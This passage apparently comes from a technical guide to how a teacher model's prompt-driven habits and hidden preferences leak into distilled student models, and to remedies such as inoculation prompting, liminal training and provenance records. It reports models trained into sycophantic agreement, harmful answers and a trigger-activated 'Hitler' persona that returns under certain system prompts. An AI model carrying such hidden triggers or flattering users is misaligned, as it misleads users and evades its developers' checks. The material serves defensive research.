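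The quickest repair is an instruction to suppress the artifact, such as the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it may not work very well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B on math conversations in which the user was always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. They tested seven instructions warning the trained model that the user might be mistaken, and even the best reduced the false agreement only slightly.

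The company should test the exact version of the model it will release, whichever repair it chooses, because Masud and Shefa found that compressing a model can strengthen a hidden preference as well as weaken it.

### Training with the generating prompt left in place

The company could have prevented much of this by keeping the tutor prompt in the training records. With the prompt $s$ in the student's input, the loss for a question $x$ becomes

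$$-\sum_s P(s \mid x) \sum_y p_T(y \mid x, s)\, \log p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x, s).$$

The student now has a separate target for each prompt and no longer has to learn their average. It can make puns under the tutor prompt and write plainly otherwise.

This has a price, which is clearest when the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, with weights $\theta$. If nobody filters the responses, the average update is

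$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x, s)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, s) = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x, s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The prompted student already behaves like the prompted teacher, so it has nothing to learn on average, and neither the puns nor the step-by-step teaching becomes a default habit. A better teacher or a filter gives the student something to learn, but some of the persona can then spread to its unprompted behavior too, because the same weights produce its behavior with and without the prompt.

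Dubiński and colleagues tested keeping the prompt during training, using one that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. To make sure that training would change the model, they discarded every response containing a word that began with "a". GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers gave no harmful answers to general questions when an opposite prompt asked for right answers. With the original prompt, 11.6% of its answers were harmful, compared with 21.6% after training on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B. The original prompt asked for wrong answers only to trivia questions, so even with that prompt, the behavior had spread beyond the instruction.

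### Inoculation prompting

A company that has lost the generating prompt can write a substitute. It can use inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in 2025. The company adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to each training record, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already makes the trait likely, training is less likely to change the model's default behavior.

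In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in capitalized Spanish. Without an added instruction in the training records, the model also answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish. When every training record included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles a dataset in which only one slice has a persona. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the student used Spanish about 60% of the time. When an instruction to answer in Spanish was included with only the Spanish half, the student never answered in Spanish without that instruction. A company could likewise keep the tutor prompt on the tutor's records and leave the other records unchanged.

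The method also worked on a hidden trait. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favorite animal about 10% of the time, and 25% after training on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher. Every added instruction that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. A developer who has to write the instruction therefore needs to know the trait quite precisely, while one who kept the generating prompt can put it back.

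Wichers and colleagues found a way to choose between candidate instructions. In four settings, instructions that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training also tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Changing the wording of one instruction from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made it much less effective against false agreement. On clean data, the method did no significant harm to the main tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions.

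### How far the behavior still spreads

Some of the apparent success comes from a less selective effect, in which the student ties everything it learns to a line that appears in every record. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, had a model answer about 10,000 questions in playful French. They wanted a student to learn the French but not the playfulness, so they trained it with the instruction "Give a playful response to the following message". Without the instruction, the student showed little of either trait. Even an irrelevant fact about bismuth, placed in every record, suppressed some traits.

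This can't explain all of the effect, because real inoculation prompts reduced harmful behavior more than placebo prompts did in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*. With strong prompts, the rate in three models fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

The suppressed behavior can return under surprising prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data. When they asked its name in the format of those answers, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained new models with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the system prompt. Most of these models almost never gave the name without a system prompt, but nearly always gave it with that line. Some also gave it with the system prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" or "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

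The last result suggests that combining repairs could backfire. If a company trains with "finish with a joke" and later tells the student "never finish with a joke", the second instruction could bring back the jokes. The company should test the student with no prompt, with the training prompt, and with prompts that share its wording or contradict it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that revived a behavior more strongly also produced internal activations closer to those of the training prompt, so the company can use this similarity to choose further tests.

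Replacing an ordinary instruction with a special marker doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unsafe behavior to an invented token, but related prompts without the token still increased that behavior. Including the teacher's reasoning in the training data may help more. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' trivia experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers under the training prompt 6.3% of the time when trained without the reasoning and 3.1% when trained with it.

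Suppressing a habit also doesn't teach the student what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models trained this way rarely both corrected a user's false claim and gave the right answer.

### Varying the prompts

If too much of the student's behavior comes to depend on one fixed line, one remedy is to vary the line's wording. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of rewordings of the playful instruction, the student regained most of its French and became only slightly more playful. In most of their other experiments, though, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. They trained one student per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

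Dymkiewicz and colleagues got more consistent results by varying the prompts on clean examples only. They kept the inoculation prompt on the mixed examples, gave the clean 5% a wide range of ordinary prompts, and repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training run. Compared with inoculating every record, this reduced the unwanted trait in all six cases, and the students kept more of the wanted trait on average.

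Mislabeling mixed examples as clean brought back much of the unwanted trait, while mislabeling clean ones as mixed did little harm. So in the tutor data, a response that might contain a joke should keep the joke instruction.

Developers can also vary the personas that write the data. In the earlier example, one persona wrote 10% of the data and made "shenanigans" 5.9 times as common. If 20 personas shared that 10% and only one overused the word, its rate would rise by just 24%. Habits that all the personas share would not become rarer.

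Mixing in more harmless data has a similar limit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture that was 20% insecure code. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were harmful, compared with 22.3% when the prompt resembled the code data.

### A different teacher, or a slower start

Choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student weakens most hidden signals, but the student can still pick up the teacher's visible style. Yanagisawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano solve math problems in French and trained a small Qwen2.5 model on the solutions. Within 100 steps, the student answered more than 90% of unrelated English questions in French.

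They also used this student to test their own method, liminal training, which keeps the student close to its original behavior at the beginning of training. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}),$$

where $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

| Training | Answers in French, averaged over training | Math accuracy |
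|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Liminal training also reduced the hidden animal preferences. In the math experiments, the average increase in preference fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, and accuracy rose almost as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. The shortfall was larger for Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy gain was 7.3 points smaller.

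Paraphrasing and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently. However, the paraphrasing test was weak because it reworded the instructions around each problem but not the teacher's responses. Stopping training early didn't prevent the preferences.

Liminal training would be less suitable if the company wanted to keep part of the style. Its penalty on all early change may hold back the tutor's step-by-step teaching along with its puns, and it can't remove a habit the student already had. Riché and colleagues tested a similar penalty in nine experiments where they wanted a student to adopt one trait but not another, and it did worst of the methods they compared. Their penalty stayed constant and applied to neutral conversations, so their result doesn't directly conflict with the result for liminal training.

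Riché and colleagues' method replaces the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter that already has the unwanted trait. Developers attach the adapter during training and remove it afterwards. This method can work when no prompt brings out the trait, and left fewer surprising triggers than inoculation prompting did. Artifacts of a generating prompt are by definition traits that a prompt can bring out, at least in the teacher, so inoculation prompting, the simpler method, will often be enough.

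### Keeping records

A company can delete a prompt from the training text and still keep it in its records. Each example should carry an identifier linked to the prompt that generated it, the exact version of the teacher, and its filter history, including any scores and rewrites. For saved rollouts, the record should also include the reward. The company should keep the rejected responses, or at least count them, because otherwise nobody can tell which kinds of responses a filter tended to keep.

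Suppose a student model has started including "buckle up" in its replies to users, and 9,300 of its 4 million training examples contain the phrase. If the company recorded where each example came from, it can group the data by source instead of having to search for whatever those examples have in common.

| Generating prompt | Teacher | Examples | With "buckle up" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Version 1 | 2,400,000 | 240 | 0.01% |
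| Plain | Version 2 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Tutor | Version 1 | 300,000 | 60 | 0.02% |
| Tutor | Version 2 | 200,000 | 8,000 | 4.0% |
| Unknown (purchased) | Unknown | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |

One slice makes up 5% of the data but contains 86% of the uses of the phrase. The first teacher rarely used the phrase under the tutor prompt, and the second teacher rarely used it under the plain prompt, so the likely cause is the combination of the second teacher and the tutor prompt.

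Auditors can use the filter history to check whether filtering made a phrase more common, which they can't tell from the final data alone. Suppose the second teacher wrote 400,000 tutor responses, of which 8,400 contained the phrase, and a reward model kept 95% of the responses with the phrase and 49% of the rest. The share of responses with the phrase would rise from 2.1% to 4.0%. The company should fix the filter as well as the prompt, or the next batch could have the same problem.

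The slices may also differ in their questions, so the company still needs a prompt ablation to confirm the cause. But it can run the ablation on a sample from a single slice, and if the tutor prompt is responsible, it only has to regenerate 200,000 responses rather than investigate 4 million.

The purchased slice is harder to repair. Dubiński and colleagues note that different internal teams and outside suppliers contribute to post-training datasets. Mixed and purchased sets often arrive without their prompts or filter history. If the supplier's data mixed plain responses with responses like the second teacher's tutoring, about 22% would have to be tutoring to give a rate of 0.9%. The company can ask the supplier for its prompts. If the supplier can't provide them, the company should at least keep the purchase as a labelled slice so that it can train a student without it.
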